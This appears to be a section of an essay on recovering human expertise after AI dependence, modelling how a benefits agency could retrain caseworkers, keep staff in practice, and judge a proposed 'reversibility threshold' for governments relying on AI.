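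In these equations, continued delegation is a bigger obstacle than lost skill. If people give all the work to AI, they learn nothing, however much time passes. If the AI is better than they are and they delegate even a little, they gradually delegate more. A benefits office that switched its AI off for a month and then let staff use it whenever they liked would gradually come to depend on it again. A lasting ban would keep delegation (D) at zero, and skill would return. The model therefore gives more reason for optimism about a lasting withdrawal of AI than the paper's conclusions do.

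People also recover a lost capacity sooner if courses, manuals and apprenticeships survive. The paper represents these by a higher ε and recommends keeping it above about 0.10. At 0.10, recovery from zero takes about 3.5/α instead of 5.9/α.

### Who trains the first recruits?

The equations do not account for teachers, but an office rebuilding its workforce can train only as many recruits as its experienced staff can supervise.

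Consider an invented agency that needs 250 skilled caseworkers once its AI has gone. Half of the skilled staff can teach at any one time, each taking four trainees for six months. A group of 10 would provide five teachers, who would train 20 people and bring the total to 30. The number of skilled staff can therefore triple in each round:

skilled staff after n rounds = starting number × 3ⁿ

An agency that starts with 60 people can reach 180 after six months and pass 250 in the second round. One that starts with 10 needs three rounds, reaching 30, then 90, then 250. An agency with nobody must find teachers elsewhere before it can begin.

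The difference between 60 and 10 is only six months, but it matters more than its length suggests because teachers cannot decide claims while they are teaching. The table assumes that the agency uses only as many teachers as it needs in the final round.

| Time since the AI stopped | Starting with 60 | Starting with 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First six months | 30 deciding claims, 30 teaching | 5 deciding claims, 5 teaching |
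| Second six months | 162 deciding claims, 18 teaching | 15 deciding claims, 15 teaching |
| Third six months | 250 deciding claims | 50 deciding claims, 40 teaching |
| After 18 months | 250 deciding claims | 250 deciding claims |

If each caseworker decides 20 claims a week, the first agency falls about 160,000 claims behind before it is fully staffed, and the second about 354,000. Both would need some other way to pay people in the meantime, such as provisional awards.

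Real agencies would probably be slower, because the example assumes that every trainee qualifies, nobody leaves, and new caseworkers can teach as soon as they finish training. If one trainee in four dropped out, an agency starting with 10 caseworkers would need four rounds instead of three. If training took two years, as it might for a harder job, three rounds would take six years.

An organisation with no experts of its own can sometimes borrow them, as AccComp did from its software supplier and the FAA did from the armed forces. This works when the lender has kept the skill. If every benefits agency in a country had relied on the same kind of AI for 15 years, they might all have no experts to lend. Retired caseworkers could help at first, but there would be fewer each year.

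With enough notice, the agency could also use the AI system to teach trainees before switching it off. The Turkish school experiment suggests that the system should give trainees hints and make them do the work themselves. Someone would still have to check whether it was teaching them well, so it could help a small group of experts train more people but not fully replace those experts.

### Keeping people in practice

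An organisation can avoid much of this rebuilding by keeping some people in practice while the AI is working. Suppose the agency still employs 250 former caseworkers in other jobs. It could have each of them decide claims without AI one day a week, or have 50 of them do so full time. Both options take the same amount of labour but provide different fallbacks.

| Measure | Labour used each year | Available when the AI stops | Main weakness |
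|---|---|---|---|
| One day a week for all 250 | 50 full-time jobs | 250 people with some recent practice | They have to leave their other jobs, and one day may be too little |
| A full-time core of 50 | 50 full-time jobs | 50 well-practised people, who can train the rest within a year | A large backlog builds up during the first six months |
| Two drill days a year for all 250 | Just over 2 full-time jobs | 250 people who have recently tried the work | Two days are too few to maintain most skills |

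This labour isn't all wasted, because people decide real claims while they practise. The agency mainly loses the difference between what it pays them and what the AI would have cost for the same claims.

One day a week corresponds to the 20% rule in *The enrichment paradox*. The paper's equation also shows how much practice people would need to keep their skill steady. Learning has to balance forgetting, and if we ignore the very small ε, the share of work that people must do themselves is

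p = β/[β + α(1 − H)]

The simulations set α at 0.05 and β at 0.03. At these values, people who wanted to stay at 0.8 would have to do 75% of the work. The paper's estimate for colonoscopy sets α at 1 and β at 0.02, which gives 9%. The right share could therefore be much higher or lower than 20%, and an agency would have to find it by testing its own staff.

The colonoscopy studies also leave it unclear whether reserved practice preserves skill, since doctors in both Japan and Poland kept doing many examinations without AI, and only the Polish doctors may have become worse. Reserved practice probably works better if people have to concentrate as they would on their own, so caseworkers should decide before they see the AI's decision.

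In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, propose building practice into the software that divides work between people and AI. It might occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise give to AI, purely to preserve their skills. It would also track what junior staff can do, choose tasks slightly beyond their ability, and withdraw its help as they improve. Experts might have to write down the reasons for a judgement, or list in advance how it could go wrong.

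These ideas address two weaknesses at AccComp, where the accountants could ignore the explanations and newcomers never learned the harder cases. But Tomašev and colleagues have not tested the system, and they describe its drawbacks only as "minor inefficiencies". If the same AI organised the practice and the office had to switch it off, the office could lose the training programme and the records of who could do what, so it should keep copies of both elsewhere.

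Drills are much cheaper than regular practice and are useful mainly for finding gaps. If AccComp had closed a set of accounts without its software before losing access to it, and then compared the results with the software's, it would probably have found the missing depreciation step. A one-day drill with no comparison might have missed it, because the mistake went unnoticed for months. A good drill for the benefits agency would therefore include unusual claims, and someone would check every decision afterwards.

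The simulations in *The enrichment paradox* also suggest that people keep more skill when AI is unreliable. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, average skill was 0.346, compared with 0.127 when it never failed. Planned interruptions could give staff similar practice without surprising the public. According to the paper, the FAA already recommends that airline pilots fly by hand more when their workload is low.

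A standing core of experts can also check samples of the AI's work, update the manuals and train new staff. But it has to be large enough to survive resignations. AccComp had given the job of keeping up with the rules to one person, which let the others stop paying attention and left the firm exposed when that person resigned.

All these measures cost money while the AI is working well, and a firm that pays for them may lose business to one that doesn't. AccComp's accounting manager said margins in his business were so thin that automation was "the way to go". A regulator could require every firm in an industry to keep a tested fallback, so that none would gain an advantage by dropping it.

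### Is there a point of no return?

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" for governments that rely on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Until a government crosses the threshold, it can still rebuild human expertise through its normal processes, but after that, rebuilding would cost so much more than using AI that no institution would choose to do it.

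In Sahoo's simulation, institutions reach this point after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years under other assumptions. These figures are weak evidence because the simulation assumes that people cannot recover lost capacity and does not test whether they could. Its equation for human capacity reduces it by a fraction in any year when people delegate work or leave their capacity unused, and has no term for training, so capacity can only stay the same or fall. The sources for the rates of loss are also doubtful. Sahoo supports a monthly loss of complex skills with an article called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which, judging by its title, concerns a different kind of memory and finds no such decay.

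The idea is more useful than the dates. On this view, the obstacle is the choice between paying for people and paying for AI, which fits what happened at AccComp. The accountants there asked for the automation back, and they relearned the work because managers refused. A ban would have a similar effect, since an agency that could not use AI would no longer have a cheaper option than training people. The agency would still face pressure to have the ban lifted, especially if claimants were waiting months for decisions.

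If an agency knows its deadline, its managers can calculate the minimum number of skilled workers it needs at the start. Suppose the invented agency learns in advance when its AI will stop and uses the time to train people at the same rate as before. The table shows how many skilled caseworkers it must start with to reach 250 by the deadline.

| Notice before the AI stops | Skilled staff needed at the start |
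|---|---|
| 6 months | 84 |
| 12 months | 28 |
| 18 months | 10 |
| 24 months | 4 |

A regulator could ask the agency for this number each year and test whether the people it counts can decide claims unaided. With a year's notice, 28 skilled caseworkers would be just enough. If two of them retired and nobody replaced them, the agency would reach the deadline 16 people short.
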